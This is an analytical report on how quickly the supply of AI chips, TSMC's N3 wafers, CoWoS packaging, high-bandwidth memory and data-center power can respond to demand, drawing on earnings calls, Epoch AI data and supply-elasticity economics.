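# How fixed the supply of AI chips, packaging and data-center power is over months to a few years

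## What it means for hardware supply to be fixed in the short run

Developers train and run AI models on accelerators, chip packages built for very large volumes of simple arithmetic. Nvidia's GPUs and Google's TPUs are the best known. A developer can improve its systems by adding accelerators, which depends on factories and power lines, or by finding better techniques, which can happen at any time. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) estimates the historical gain from better algorithms at a factor of two to six a year, on top of the growth in hardware. At that rate, the gain over six months is a factor of roughly 1.4 to 2.4.

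Suppose researchers find a technique six months earlier than they otherwise would have. How much of the gain anyone can use before more hardware exists depends on how much, and how soon, hardware supply can respond to news.

### From wafer to powered building

AI accelerators are made from wafers, discs of silicon about 30 centimetres across. *How AI Chips Are Made*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), describes how a chip factory, or fab, builds circuits on a wafer in hundreds of steps. Machines then cut the wafer into separate chips, called dies. One company, TSMC of Taiwan, fabricates nearly all leading AI chips.

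The next step is advanced packaging, which places the processor dies and stacks of memory close together and connects them in one package. TSMC calls its main version CoWoS. The stacks are high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make in their own plants and which must be available before packaging starts. Manufacturers then mount the finished accelerators in servers and the servers in racks.

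The racks go into a data center, a building with cooling, networking and a large supply of electricity. One accelerator draws around 1,000 watts at full load. When the grid cannot supply the power, accelerators sit in warehouses, according to *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026) by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI and produces much of the public data on this hardware. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers* estimates that OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, will need enough electricity for the population of Seattle.

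### Elasticity, and why it needs a period

Economists measure the response of supply by its price elasticity. The definition in OpenStax's *Key Concepts and Summary* is the usual one:

price elasticity of supply = percentage change in quantity supplied ÷ percentage change in price

In discussions of AI hardware, "fixed" supply usually means that the price elasticity of supply, the percentage change in output divided by the percentage change in price, is close to zero. If an unexpected rise in demand pushes the price of accelerators up by 50%, and output ends up 5% higher than it would have been, the elasticity is 0.1. Supply is inelastic when the elasticity is below one. If it were exactly zero, no price increase would raise output at all.

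An elasticity of supply means little unless it is tied to a period of time. The stock example is high-quality Scotch whisky. If its price rises today, Macmillan's *The Elasticity of Supply* points out, supply cannot increase for at least ten years. The elasticity is therefore zero over one year, but it may be quite high over twenty. A companion text, Macmillan's *Elasticity of Supply*, distinguishes three periods. In the "market period" the quantity on offer cannot change, so a rise in demand moves only the price. In the short run, firms get more out of their existing plants by using more of other inputs. In the long run, they build new plants, and rivals enter.

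Epoch AI's model of the supply chain assumes that fabs make the logic dies about 16 weeks before an accelerator ships, and that packaging happens about 8 weeks before. So an extra wafer that enters production today adds nothing to shipments for nearly four months, whatever anyone pays. Until then, shipments can rise only by drawing on inventories and half-finished goods. The short run follows, which here means the period in which nobody can add factories, production lines or power connections beyond those already under way. Its length varies because a packaging line and a grid connection take different amounts of time to add.

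Supply does respond a little in the short run. For example, TSMC is converting 5-nanometer tools to make more 3-nanometer chips and getting more wafers from its existing plants, according to TechSoda's *TSMC Q1 Earnings*.

An elasticity of supply calculated from list prices alone would make supply look more responsive than it is, because buyers also pay in ways that list prices leave out. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* recounts reports that major customers have offered to fund new production lines for SK Hynix and to cover the cost of the lithography machines inside them. Such funding pays for future supply and does not appear in the price of memory, so the price change in the elasticity's denominator would understate how hard buyers have pushed for more supply.

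### Lead time, cycle time and ramp

When someone calls chip supply slow, they may have any of three durations in mind.

Cycle time is how long a wafer or package spends being processed in a plant that is already running. ECIA, a trade association for electronic components, measures it from the start to the finish of a wafer lot. The trade outlet EMSNow puts it at about 12 weeks on average and 14 to 20 weeks for advanced processes.

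Lead time runs from an order or a decision to delivery or first output. For a chip, it includes the cycle time plus assembly, testing and packaging, which EMSNow says can add up to six weeks, for a total of as much as 26 weeks. It also includes any wait for a place on the production line. When a fab fills up, lead times lengthen but cycle times don't, so a lengthening lead time is a sign of scarce capacity and doesn't measure how fast the machines run.

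A factory also has a lead time, followed by a ramp, the period in which a new plant goes from first output to full volume at a normal yield (the share of chips that work). Bohn and Terwiesch (2001) explain why the ramp takes so long. Engineers understand a new process poorly at first, so yields and production rates are both low. They learn by running experiments, which use capacity that could have made goods for sale. A manufacturer that makes as many wafers as it can during a shortage therefore delays, to some degree, the learning that would raise its output later.

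TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, said in remarks reproduced by the semiconductor trade site SemiWiki that a fab takes two to three years to build and another one to two years to ramp up. A fab therefore reaches full volume three to five years after the decision to build it, and a year or more after it opens.

### Inelastic supply can grow fast

Hardware supply can be fixed in the short run and still grow quickly over time. Isabel Juniewicz and Josh You at Epoch AI estimate that the computing power of the AI chips suppliers add each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, doubling every nine months, which is far faster than most heavy industries grow.

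Elasticity depends on the gap between what suppliers deliver after a surprise and what they would have delivered without it. Suppose they plan to raise quarterly output from 100 units to 250 over a year, but a breakthrough lifts prices by 20% and output reaches 255. Output has grown by 155%, but the breakthrough added only 5 units, or 2% of the planned 250. Dividing that 2% by the 20% price rise gives an elasticity of 0.1.

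Most of this year's new supply reflects forecasts that TSMC and its customers agreed on well before this year's news. TSMC's management has said, in remarks also carried by SemiWiki, that it now plans capacity with customers at least two to three years ahead and is moving up the schedules of existing fab projects where it can.

In 2023, supply seemed to respond to news within a year. Quarterly additions of computing power grew at a rate of roughly six times a year, which Epoch AI connects with the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4 and with Nvidia's new H100 chip. Part of the jump came from the new chip, because a better design yields more computing power per wafer. Another part may have come from wafers and packaging lines that suppliers switched to AI from other products, when AI's share of the total was still small. Epoch AI's growth rate does not separate these causes. Still, 2023 is a reason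 not to assume that the elasticity of supply is near zero in every year and for every input, since it depends on how much slack suppliers have.

### Stock and flow

The compute stock is all the computing hardware in operation, and the compute flow is what suppliers add to it in a given period. Researchers and customers use the stock, but news can change only the flow, so even a real rise in output changes the stock slowly.

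Suppose installed compute grows evenly from 100 to 200 units in a year, with suppliers adding 50 units in each half. If a breakthrough at midyear leads them to raise second-half output by 10%, which would be a strong response for this industry at such short notice, they add 5 extra units. The year then ends at 205 units instead of 200, an increase of 2.5%. At one doubling a year, the stock grows by that much in about 13 days (log₂ 1.025 × 365), so the extra output brings the hardware forward by less than two weeks.

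To match a technique that arrives six months early, the stock at the end of the year would have to be about 283 units, the size it would otherwise have reached six months later. Suppliers would have to make 83 more units than the 50 they had planned for that half-year, an increase in output of about 166%.

Real computing capacity grows faster than this, so new shipments are larger relative to the old stock, but the result barely changes. According to the notes to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, its database of shipments, the last two years account for a large majority of all the compute in existence. If the stock grows smoothly by 2.5 times a year, from 100 to 250 units, suppliers add about 92 units in the second half. Raising output by 10% in that half leaves the stock 3.7% larger at the end of the year, which equals about 14 days of normal growth. Faster growth increases the amount of extra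 hardware but also shortens the time the stock would normally take to grow by that amount, and the two effects nearly cancel.

These calculations overstate the supply response in one respect, because they count extra output as usable as soon as suppliers make it. Epoch AI notes that delivered chips may need more time before they are installed and brought online. When it tracks construction sites, it assumes by default that interior work, racks and networking take 150 days between a finished roof and first operation. An operator with an empty, powered hall can move faster, but one without may have to start from bare land. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* says that even the largest AI data centers, which companies build extraordinarily fast, take up to two years from that point.

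### The binding constraint

So far "hardware" has stood for one thing. An accelerator at work needs dies, packaging, memory and power together, and for a given design it needs them in fixed proportions. Nobody can make up for a missing memory stack with a second processor die. Output then follows the scarcest input:

working accelerators = the smallest of (dies, packaging, memory, power), each counted by the number of accelerators it suffices for

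Suppose there are enough dies for 120 accelerators, packaging for 100, memory for 90 and power for 110. Output is 90 because memory is the binding constraint, the input whose shortage limits output at a given time. Adding 20% more packaging would not change that. Adding 20% more memory would provide enough for 108 accelerators, but output would rise only to 100, because packaging would become the binding constraint. Relieving one shortage usually raises output only until another input limits it.

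The inputs differ a lot in how much supply AI companies could take from other buyers. Epoch AI estimates that the four largest designers of AI chips used over 90% of the world's CoWoS packaging and HBM in 2025, but only about 12% of the advanced logic dies. AI companies could in principle get more dies by outbidding makers of phones and laptops, but other buyers used little of the packaging and HBM.

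Fixed proportions are a simplification, since chip designs vary in how much memory they carry. During 2025 designers moved towards memory-heavy chips such as Nvidia's B300 and Google's TPU v7, and moving back towards chips with less memory would let a short supply of memory equip more chips. But a new design takes a year or longer, according to people in the field who spoke to IAPS, so within a few months a company can only change the mix of its existing designs.

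In the short run, paying more does little to relieve a binding constraint. Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, a study of chokepoints in the supply chain, explains why using the standard result that when the price of an input rises by 1%, the unit cost of the product rises by 1% times that input's share of the cost. If an input makes up a hundredth of the cost of an accelerator and its price doubles, the accelerator costs about 1% more, and buyers would hardly notice. But if the input is unavailable, nobody can make the product at any price. Akimitsu's example is gallium, a metal that chips need in tiny amounts, but the same reasoning applies to any cheap part without a substitute.

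### The argument

With these terms in place, the case for thinking that an early idea brings little can be put as three premises and a conclusion.

1. An idea pays out through hardware: developers need accelerators to test it, to train models with it and to serve those models to users.
2. Suppliers cannot expand wafers, packaging, memory and power within the head start, that is, within the time by which the idea came early.
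3. Developers cannot move or stretch existing hardware enough to make up for it.

Therefore the head start yields little that lasts.

Premise 2 is easier to defend than it looks. The scarcest input limits output, so the premise holds if just one of the four inputs has no slack and cannot expand. Premise 3 is harder to defend, because there are many ways to get more from existing machines and a single large one would refute it. Premise 1 can be doubted for a different reason. Some ideas make the same result possible with less hardware, and a developer can apply them to the machines it already owns.

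Both later premises also depend on the length of the head start. Over three months, premise 2 follows almost directly from manufacturing cycle times. Over three years, new fabs begin to open, and the premise is false for at least some inputs. The conclusion is consistent with a temporary gain. A developer that has a technique six months early can run it on its existing machines for those six months, which may be worth a good deal. But according to the argument, little of the advantage remains after the date when the technique would have appeared anyway.

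## Leading-edge wafers: building factories and getting more from existing ones

Most AI accelerators use processor dies made on two of TSMC's nodes, or generations of manufacturing technology. Nvidia's Blackwell chips use a process in the 5-nanometer generation, N5, and their successor, Rubin, uses the 3-nanometer generation, N3. TSMC began volume production of a newer node, N2, at the end of 2025.

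If an unexpected idea raised demand for accelerators, TSMC could build new fabs or get more wafers out of its existing ones. Building a fab takes years, but getting more from existing fabs takes months, so the claim that chip supply is fixed depends largely on how much more those fabs can produce.

### From a site to a full production line

A new fab first needs land, permits, water and electricity. In January, on TSMC's *Q4 2025 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026), chief executive C.C. Wei said he worried first about having enough electricity to expand in Taiwan. In Arizona, TSMC had by then started building its third fab and was still applying for permits for the fourth.

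Contractors then put up the building and its cleanroom, where filtered air protects the wafers from dust. The production tools go in next. The lithography machines that print the finest patterns with extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light are the hardest to get. Only ASML, a Dutch company, makes them, and chipmakers usually order them a year or more ahead. ASML can't increase production quickly either. On TSMC's July 2026 call, *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026), an analyst mentioned that ASML had just announced an expansion of its EUV capacity for 2028. A chipmaker might get a machine sooner by taking another's place in line, but that doesn't increase the total number of machines.

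Even a finished fab building adds no output within a year if it has no tools in it yet. Engineers still have to install the tools, adjust them and run test wafers until the new line matches an existing one. Customers then check that their own chips work when they come from the new plant. At TSMC's second Arizona fab, for example, the building was complete in January 2026, and TSMC planned to move the tools in during the year. Volume production is due in the third quarter of 2027, at least 17 months after the building was finished.

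Production then has to ramp up. N2 entered volume production in the fourth quarter of 2025 but made up only 3% of TSMC's sales in the second quarter of 2026 and 8% in the third, according to Focus Taiwan's *TSMC raises 2026 sales growth forecast to 44%, leaves capex unchanged* (2026). A new fab for an older node should ramp up faster, because the engineers already understand the process. Wei said in January that the defect rate in Arizona almost equalled Taiwan's.

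### Why a running fab still needs about four months

Even when a fab has spare capacity, an advanced wafer takes 14 to 20 weeks to make, as noted earlier. The fab builds each chip layer by layer, and every layer requires depositing material, printing a pattern, etching and cleaning. At an average of a day and a half per layer, an 80-layer process would take 120 days, or about 17 weeks.

Wafers spend much of that time queuing for shared machines. A fab can therefore rush a few urgent batches by making others wait longer, but it can't rush them all.

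The long cycle also means that a great many wafers are in process at any moment. The number follows from a standard rule of queueing theory:

wafers in process = wafers started per month × cycle time in months

If a node starts 150,000 wafers a month and each takes four months to finish, about 600,000 are in production at any time. Every chip design needs its own set of masks, the stencils for its patterns, so a half-finished phone processor can't become a GPU. TSMC can change which chips it starts next, but the wafers already in production determine what it will finish over roughly the next four months.

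### How long construction takes

The largest body of evidence on building times comes from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, and covers 635 fabs built between 1990 and 2020. These fabs took an average of 682 days, a little over 22 months, to go from groundbreaking to the start of production. The average was 736 days in the United States and 654 in Taiwan, a difference of less than three months.

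Exyte, an engineering company that designs and builds fabs, gives a much wider gap, saying it takes about 19 months to build a fab in Taiwan and 38 in the United States. It attributes the gap mainly to Taiwan's faster permits and round-the-clock crews.

CSET's average counts time from groundbreaking, so it leaves out any earlier wait for permits. It also covers three decades and plants of every kind, including many that were far smaller and simpler than a fab for N3. Exyte's figures come from a builder and cover construction, but a finished building still needs tools and test runs before it makes anything for sale. CSET's average is the better guide to how long the industry has usually needed, while Exyte's figures are more relevant to building a large modern fab in a country that hasn't built many lately.

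TSMC announced its first Arizona fab in May 2020, broke ground in 2021 and reached high-volume production in the fourth quarter of 2024. That is about four and a half years from the announcement, which people often round to five. By CSET's count it took roughly three and a half years, compared with an American average of two. But it was TSMC's first leading-edge fab in the United States, and Wei said in April 2026 that the company had learned a lot there and was much more confident of making good progress than a year before.

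A company that starts building a fab in response to news will get no wafers from it for at least a year and a half, whichever figure is used.

### TSMC's statements and its own plans

In TSMC's *Q1 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026), held in April, Wei repeated several times his rule that a fab takes two to three years to build and another one to two to ramp up, with "no shortcuts". He was partly answering a question about Terafab, Elon Musk's plan to make chips himself. TSMC benefits if its customers believe that a rival can't appear quickly, so the rule is worth checking.

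In July Wei also spoke of five to seven years for a whole new node. That includes developing the technology as well as building and ramping up the capacity, so it doesn't apply to another fab for a process TSMC already runs.

TSMC's plan for N3 is a better test. TSMC normally adds no capacity to a node once it has reached its target. In April 2026 Wei announced an exception because of AI demand and named three fabs. In October TSMC added another in Tainan, as NOWnews' *台積電法說會重點一次看！營收、獲利單季新高 德州擴廠有新進展* (2026) reported.

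| Fab | Named in the N3 plan | Volume production due | Months in between | State of the building when named |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tainan, first addition | April 2026 | first half of 2027 | 8 to 14 | start date not given |
| Arizona, second fab | April 2026 | third quarter of 2027 | 14 to 17 | complete |
| Kumamoto, Japan, second fab | April 2026 | 2028 | 20 to 32 | under construction |
| Tainan, second addition | October 2026 | first half of 2028 | 14 to 20 | start date not given |

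The table appears to contradict Wei, since both Tainan fabs are due in well under two years. For Arizona and Japan, the explanation is that TSMC had already finished the Arizona building and started the Japanese one by January. It still hadn't settled which technology the Japanese fab would use. Much of April's news was therefore a decision about what to put into those buildings.

TSMC almost certainly also began building the Tainan fab before announcing it in April. At the Taiwanese average construction time of 654 days, a fab opening in the first half of 2027 would have broken ground between March and September 2025. Focus Taiwan reported in April that TSMC "is building" the lines there, which is consistent with an earlier start, but Wei said "adding", which could describe either planned or ongoing construction. The site also helps because TSMC already runs a cluster of fabs in Tainan and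 doesn't have to start from bare land.

TSMC may have decided to build the factory announced in October in response to 2026 demand, since at the average pace work on it would have begun between March and September of that year. If so, responding to demand takes roughly a year and a half to two years from groundbreaking to first production on a prepared site, a little faster than Wei's rule. Ramping up production takes additional time.

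TSMC's spending adds supply after the same delay. Asked in January whether the company's 2026 budget of $52–56 billion would ease the shortage, Wei said it would contribute "almost none" in 2026 and a little in 2027. TSMC expected the real increase in supply in 2028 and 2029, and planned to focus on productivity until then.

### More wafers from existing fabs

TSMC has several ways to raise N3 output without waiting for new buildings.

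- It converts N5 tools. Many machines can work on either node, so TSMC moves some of its N5 equipment in Tainan over to N3 and adds whatever N3 needs beyond that.
- It moves process layers between fabs. Some layers of an N3 chip are coarse enough for the machines of an older node, and a fab with time to spare can do them. TSMC calls this "flexible capacity support" among N7, N5 and N3.
- It raises productivity, for example by cutting the time that machines stand idle. Wei said in January that using AI in TSMC's fabs had brought a gain of 1% or 2%, which costs the company nothing.
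- It clears out old plants. TSMC is winding down a fab for 6-inch wafers and one for 8-inch wafers, and will use the space to support leading-edge production.

Each of these methods has limits. Blackwell and many other accelerators use the N5 family, so converting tools to N3 may mean more Rubin dies but fewer Blackwell dies. The world still gains computing power, because the newer chips do more per wafer, but it gains less than the increase in N3 wafers alone would suggest. Moving layers to older fabs works only while those fabs have spare capacity, and TSMC reported rising utilisation through the first half of 2026, so less spare capacity remains.

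Raising productivity doesn't take capacity away from other uses, but each gain is small. A 2% gain on 150,000 wafers a month adds 3,000 wafers a month. This helps when customers are short of supply, but it isn't enough to build a new generation of AI models.

### Taking wafers from phones

AI chips took only a small share of the world's advanced logic dies in 2025, so AI companies could also get wafers that phone makers would otherwise use.

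SemiAnalysis, a semiconductor research firm, has estimated that Nvidia could make about 0.7 million more Rubin GPUs if TSMC gave it a quarter of the N3 wafer starts meant for smartphones, provided that memory and packaging keep up. Each Rubin GPU carries eight stacks of high-bandwidth memory, so the extra GPUs would need about 5.6 million more stacks, as well as more packaging.

TSMC would need different masks for this, but no new tools. The cycle time still applies, so the first extra dies would come out about four months after the switch.

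It would be a lot to ask Apple and the other phone makers to give up a quarter of their wafers at short notice. Expensive memory has weakened demand for phones in 2026, but Wei said in January and again in April that the weakness was in cheaper phones and that high-end models were selling well. High-end phones are the ones most likely to use N3. He also said that TSMC doesn't "pick-and-choose or play favorites" among its customers. The phone makers are long-standing customers with their own products to launch, and TSMC will want their orders if demand for AI falls.

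TSMC's revenue gives some idea of how much has moved from phones to AI so far. Smartphones brought in 32% of it in the fourth quarter of 2025 and 21% in the third quarter of 2026, the latter figure according to Toyo Keizai's *半導体TSMCの売上高が予想上限を超え､10～12月期も2桁増収へ…AI需要は｢減速の兆しなし｣* (2026). Over the same period, the share from high-performance computing, which includes AI accelerators, server processors and networking chips, rose from 55% to 68%. Because total revenue was growing fast, smartphone revenue fell only from about $10.8 billion to $9.8 billion a quarter, while high-performance computing revenue rose from about $18.5 billion to $31.8 billion. Even if all the lost smartphone revenue had become AI revenue, it would explain less than a tenth of that rise.

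Revenue is an imperfect measure of wafer volume. As phone makers move their newest chips to N2, where a wafer costs more, they may give up more N3 wafers than their spending suggests. But TSMC and the phone makers planned that move well in advance, and it would have freed N3 capacity even without any news about AI.

### Was N3 supply fixed in 2026?

TrendForce, a market research firm, estimates that monthly N3 capacity rose 23% to 35%, from about 130,000 wafers to between 160,000 and 175,000 in early 2026, before any of the new fabs had opened. Supply is therefore not fixed in the sense of output staying flat.

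TrendForce's estimate is plausible, though it can only be checked indirectly because TSMC doesn't publish its capacity by node. N3's share of wafer revenue went from 28% in the fourth quarter of 2025 to 33% in the third quarter of 2026, while TSMC's total revenue grew from $33.7 billion to $46.7 billion. If wafers kept roughly the same share of total revenue, N3 revenue rose by about 60% in three quarters. Higher prices, more expensive products and sales from inventory must account for part of that, but such a large increase would be hard to achieve without a substantial rise in output. N5 revenue, calculated the same way, rose by about 11%, so N3 didn't grow simply by shrinking N5.

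The estimate can't show how much of the increase was a response to news. Extra wafers that came out in early 2026 depended on tools that TSMC had ordered or started to convert in 2025, and an analyst on the January call said customers had been short of capacity since 2024. TSMC had also planned substantial growth. Another analyst said a chart from its technology symposium showed the combined capacity of N3 and N5 growing by about 25% a year from 2022 to 2027. When she asked about it in July, Wei replied only that the figure was now bigger. So TrendForce's increase is about one year of planned growth, perhaps a little more, and it came largely from decisions that TSMC had made well before.

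TSMC's sales forecasts measure the surprise more directly. In January 2026 it expected revenue for the year to grow by close to 30% in dollars, and by October it expected about 44%. The new forecast is nearly 11% higher than the old one (1.44 ÷ 1.30), and TSMC's spending on new fabs had contributed almost nothing to the increase. Most of the difference falls late in the year. Assuming steady growth from quarter to quarter, TSMC's latest guidance for the fourth quarter is about 20% above what the January forecast implied for that quarter.

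That is probably the best available ceiling on what TSMC can add within a year when customers take all it can make. The increase in wafers was smaller, because revenue also reflects prices and a shift to more expensive products, and Wei admits that TSMC's forecasts tend to be conservative. But AI customers could gain more than the average if other customers gave up wafers to them. An unplanned increase of 10% to 20% in a year would still be more than "fixed" suggests, but it is well short of the 166% that suppliers in the previous section's example would need to add to a half-year's output to match a technique that came six months early.

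As the previous section explained, list prices make supply look more responsive than it is. TSMC's would do so because it chooses to charge less than customers would pay. Wei said in July that his customers couldn't survive a sudden fourfold or fivefold increase, and finance chief Wendell Huang said in January that price rises in the last few years had only just covered the company's rising costs. Suppose N3 output grew by 27% in a year in which TSMC raised its prices by 10%. The ratio of output growth to price growth would be 2.7, which is elastic by the textbook definition, even though customers were queueing for wafers all year and most of the growth was already planned.

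### Why TSMC built too little

Fabs started in 2023 and 2024 would have relieved the shortage in 2026, but TSMC spent less in those years than before. Its capital spending was $167 billion over the five years to 2025, including $101 billion in the last three, so it averaged $33 billion a year in 2021 and 2022. It then spent about $30 billion in 2023 and $29.8 billion in 2024. It didn't pass its 2022 peak of about $36 billion until 2025, more than two years after ChatGPT's release, when it spent $40.9 billion.

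Wei said in January that investing more than $50 billion without care "will be a big disaster to TSMC for sure", and he admitted he was very nervous about whether the demand was real. A fab costs nearly as much idle as running, because most of the expense is in buildings and machines that TSMC has already paid for.

He doesn't take customers' forecasts at face value either. In July he said he believed each customer was telling him the truth, but that all their truths added together were "not a truth". If several companies each expect to win most of the AI market, their orders will add up to more than the market can use.

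Operations researchers have a standard way to work out how much to build when demand is uncertain, called the newsvendor model. Let the idle cost be what the company loses on a unit of capacity that nobody uses, and the shortage cost what it loses on a unit that customers want and can't get. The company should then build until

probability that capacity covers demand = shortage cost ÷ (shortage cost + idle cost)

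If an idle unit costs three times as much as a missing one, the right-hand side is one quarter, so the company should build an amount that falls short of demand three times out of four.

TSMC's gross margin is about two thirds, but when it can't supply a wafer it postpones most of the profit rather than losing it, because a customer who can't get a wafer this quarter will usually take it later. Moving a chip to another manufacturer means redesigning and testing it for a different process, which Wei contrasts with "buying milk from 7-Eleven". The AI company that has to wait bears much of the loss, and TSMC doesn't take that loss into account unless the customer pays it to do so or threatens to leave. Analysts asked on all three calls whether customers might turn to Intel or Samsung, and the threat of switching could probably change TSMC's behaviour more than any other pressure.

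So far, TSMC's capital spending has risen mostly because it's earning far more. Capital spending was about 33% of revenue in both 2024 and 2025. The 2026 budget, which TSMC raised to $60–64 billion in July, is 34% to 36% of the revenue it now expects. In April Huang said he expected no sudden surge in that ratio over the next several years. In October TSMC raised its sales forecast again but left the 2026 budget unchanged.

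### An expansion plan without bottlenecks, and a shortage

In July 2026 Huang said that TSMC worked with its tool suppliers well in advance and did "not foresee any bottlenecks" to its expansion plans. On the same call, an analyst suggested that demand for the newest nodes was 30% to 50% above what TSMC could supply and asked whether the gap was actually much larger. Wei described the gap as very big but wouldn't give a number.

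Both statements can be true. Huang was talking about whether TSMC can get the tools and buildings for the capacity it has decided to add. TSMC chose that amount after discounting customers' requests, and most of it arrives in 2028 or later, so customers could still be short in 2026 and 2027 even if TSMC builds on schedule.

His statement is weaker evidence on whether TSMC could add more than planned, and there are signs that doing so would be difficult. Wei said in July that the budget had grown first because of demand and second because TSMC now buys its tools at inflated prices, so part of the additional money buys no additional capacity. He also said that chip-testing machines were in short supply. In April, an analyst described cleanroom space as something of a constraint, and Wei replied that TSMC was working to speed up both the construction and the tools.

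The second Arizona fab indicates how much time TSMC can save late in a project. In April TSMC expected production in the second half of 2027, and by October it had narrowed that to the third quarter. Even with customers pressing for every wafer, six months of effort moved the date by three months at most. TSMC can save more time on a fab that is further from completion. 周 (2026), in *台積電法說四大焦點 穩定軍心*, reported that the third Arizona fab could contribute from 2028 at the earliest, ahead of its previous target.

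*台积电法说会* (张, 2026) reports that TSMC had nearly 25 construction projects under way in October 2026, and Wei described the pace as unprecedented. TSMC expects N2 capacity to more than double in 2027. A breakthrough in late 2026 would come too late to affect most of this expansion, but it could still influence which fabs TSMC starts in 2027, and those would begin to add supply around 2029, about three years later.

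## Advanced packaging and high-bandwidth memory

A processor die can't do useful work until it is packaged with stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), and in 2026 both packaging and HBM have been in short supply. Spending can relieve the packaging shortage much faster than the memory shortage. In late 2024, TSMC was on course to double its packaging capacity in 2024 and again in 2025. But extra memory wafers take "at least four to five years", according to Chey Tae-won, chairman of the group that controls the memory maker SK Hynix, quoted in March 2026 in TweakTown's *Sound the alarm, DRAM shortage and memory crisis could last until 2030*.

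### From loose dies to a working accelerator

CoWoS, short for chip-on-wafer-on-substrate, is named for the order of its assembly steps. SemiAnalysis and SemiWiki's *CoWoS® (Chip-on-Wafer-on-Substrate) Wiki* agree on the main steps.

1. A fab makes interposers, flat pieces of silicon that carry wiring and usually no transistors. Vertical connections run through each one from top to bottom.
2. Machines place processor dies and HBM stacks side by side on the interposer and bond them to it, usually through microscopic metal bumps.
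3. The interposer, with its chips on top, goes onto a substrate. This is a small board with many layers, whose wiring spreads the connections out until they are far enough apart for a normal circuit board.
4. The packager seals the assembly, adds parts that carry heat away and tests the result.

HBM needs an interposer because the wiring on a circuit board is much too coarse for its data lines. Each stack in a Blackwell GPU has 1,024 lines, so eight stacks need 8,192. A GPU that relies on HBM therefore can't ship in a simpler package while CoWoS is in short supply. Its designer could build an accelerator around ordinary memory, but that would be a new chip with far less bandwidth.

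Nvidia and others now mostly use a newer version, CoWoS-L. It replaces the single large piece of silicon with a cheaper wiring layer and puts small silicon bridges only where the chips need dense connections, which allows larger packages.

### Why packaging lines are quicker to add than fabs

The patterns on an interposer are far coarser than those on the chips above it. AnandTech's *3DFabric* notes that manufacturers often make interposers on a 65-nanometer process or similar, a technology from the 2000s. A packaging line therefore doesn't need EUV machines, which chipmakers order a year or more ahead. Its tools are cheaper and used to arrive in three to six months. Demand has since stretched that to as long as eight months, according to Tom's Hardware's *TSMC reportedly weighs 20% CoWoS price increase*. Chen (2026), in *TSMC CoWoS output reportedly to reach at least 200K wafers in 2027*,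 gave a minimum of seven to nine months.

TSMC also saves time by reusing buildings. Its AP8 packaging plant in Tainan used to make LCD panels, and a panel factory already has cleanrooms and a large power supply. TrendForce's *TSMC's CoWoS-L/ S Reportedly Fully Booked, OSAT Partners Step up* (2025) reported that tools began arriving at AP8 and at AP7 in Chiayi in the last quarter of 2025. TSMC was aiming to raise its total capacity by more than half by the end of 2026. It was also moving equipment between lines to make more of the older CoWoS-S, and moving equipment doesn't require a new building.

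Outside firms such as ASE and Amkor, which have long packaged simpler chips for others, can do some of the work too. By late 2025 TSMC was sending them some of its less demanding CoWoS products, and equipment suppliers expected ASE to more than triple its own capacity, to 20,000–25,000 wafers a month. *The Great AI Silicon Shortage* (Chiam, Xie and Wang, 2026) reports that when Nvidia learned it would get export licences for China, it had Amkor package the H200 GPUs for that market.

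Intel offers a substitute called EMIB, which connects neighbouring chips through small silicon bridges inside the substrate instead of an interposer. TecnoAndroid's *TSMC CoWoS* reports Taiwanese analysts' estimates that the newest version, EMIB-T, will provide the equivalent of 15,000–20,000 CoWoS wafers a month in 2027 and 40,000–45,000 in 2028. That would be less than a tenth of TSMC's expected capacity in 2027 and about a sixth in 2028. Amazon and Google are adopting EMIB for some of their own accelerators. But a company can't move a finished CoWoS design to EMIB in a few months, and EMIB also needs substrates, so switching to it doesn't avoid a substrate shortage.

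Packaging could probably expand faster than CoWoS has grown if nothing else were scarce. Chiam and colleagues point out that TSMC has no reason to build packaging lines for N3 wafers it can't make.

### Estimates of CoWoS capacity

TSMC gives growth rates for CoWoS but no monthly totals, so the figures below are estimates that trade publications collected from analysts, investors and suppliers. TechPowerUp's *TSMC CoWoS Capacity Doubles for Two Years, Still Insufficient* (October 2024) cites 35,000–40,000 wafers a month for 2024. TSMC said at the time that capacity was doubling that year, which implies about half as much at the end of 2023. The 2025 figure comes from the TrendForce report on AP7 and AP8, and the 2026 figure from TrendForce's *TSMC CoWoS Supply-Demand Gap Reportedly Seen Narrowing from 20% to 10%* (2026).

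| End of year | Analysts' estimates, wafers a month | Growth from midpoint to midpoint | Date of estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 17,500–20,000 (implied) | | October 2024 |
| 2024 | 35,000–40,000 | 100% (by assumption) | October 2024 |
| 2025 | 75,000–80,000 | 107% | December 2025 |
| 2026 | 120,000–140,000 | 68% | June 2026 |

Capacity has therefore grown about sevenfold in three years, or 91% a year on average. This is consistent with TSMC's expectation that capacity will grow by more than 80% a year from 2022 to 2027, which would multiply it by at least 19 (1.8⁵). Reports put 2027 capacity at 200,000 to 227,000 wafers a month, so TSMC would have started from at most 12,000 in 2022.

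One estimate for 2026 is much lower, at just over 106,000. It may be an average for the year, because the midpoint between 77,500 at the start and 130,000 at the end is about 104,000.

### Growing fast and still falling short

Forecasters have repeatedly underestimated how long the shortage would last. In 2023, SemiAnalysis' *AI Expansion* predicted that a lack of CoWoS would keep GPUs scarce through the second quarter of 2024. Three years later, TSMC still can't meet all the demand.

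The October 2024 report was fairly accurate about supply. According to the report, suppliers had originally expected 100,000–120,000 wafers a month in 2026, and urgent orders might raise this to 140,000–150,000. The latest estimates fall between the two. Even so, investors put the gap between supply and demand at about 20% in June 2026, so demand was the main surprise for the industry.

DIGITIMES, a Taiwanese technology publication, was further off in June 2025. It forecast that TSMC would reach only 88,000 wafers a month by the end of 2026 and thought a shortage that year was relatively unlikely. Its reasons seemed sensible at the time: US export controls were cutting sales to China, growth in Nvidia's high-end GPU shipments was slowing, and TSMC, Amkor and the Chinese packager SJ Semiconductor were all expanding. TSMC is now on course for about 48% more capacity than DIGITIMES forecast,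 and customers still face a shortage.

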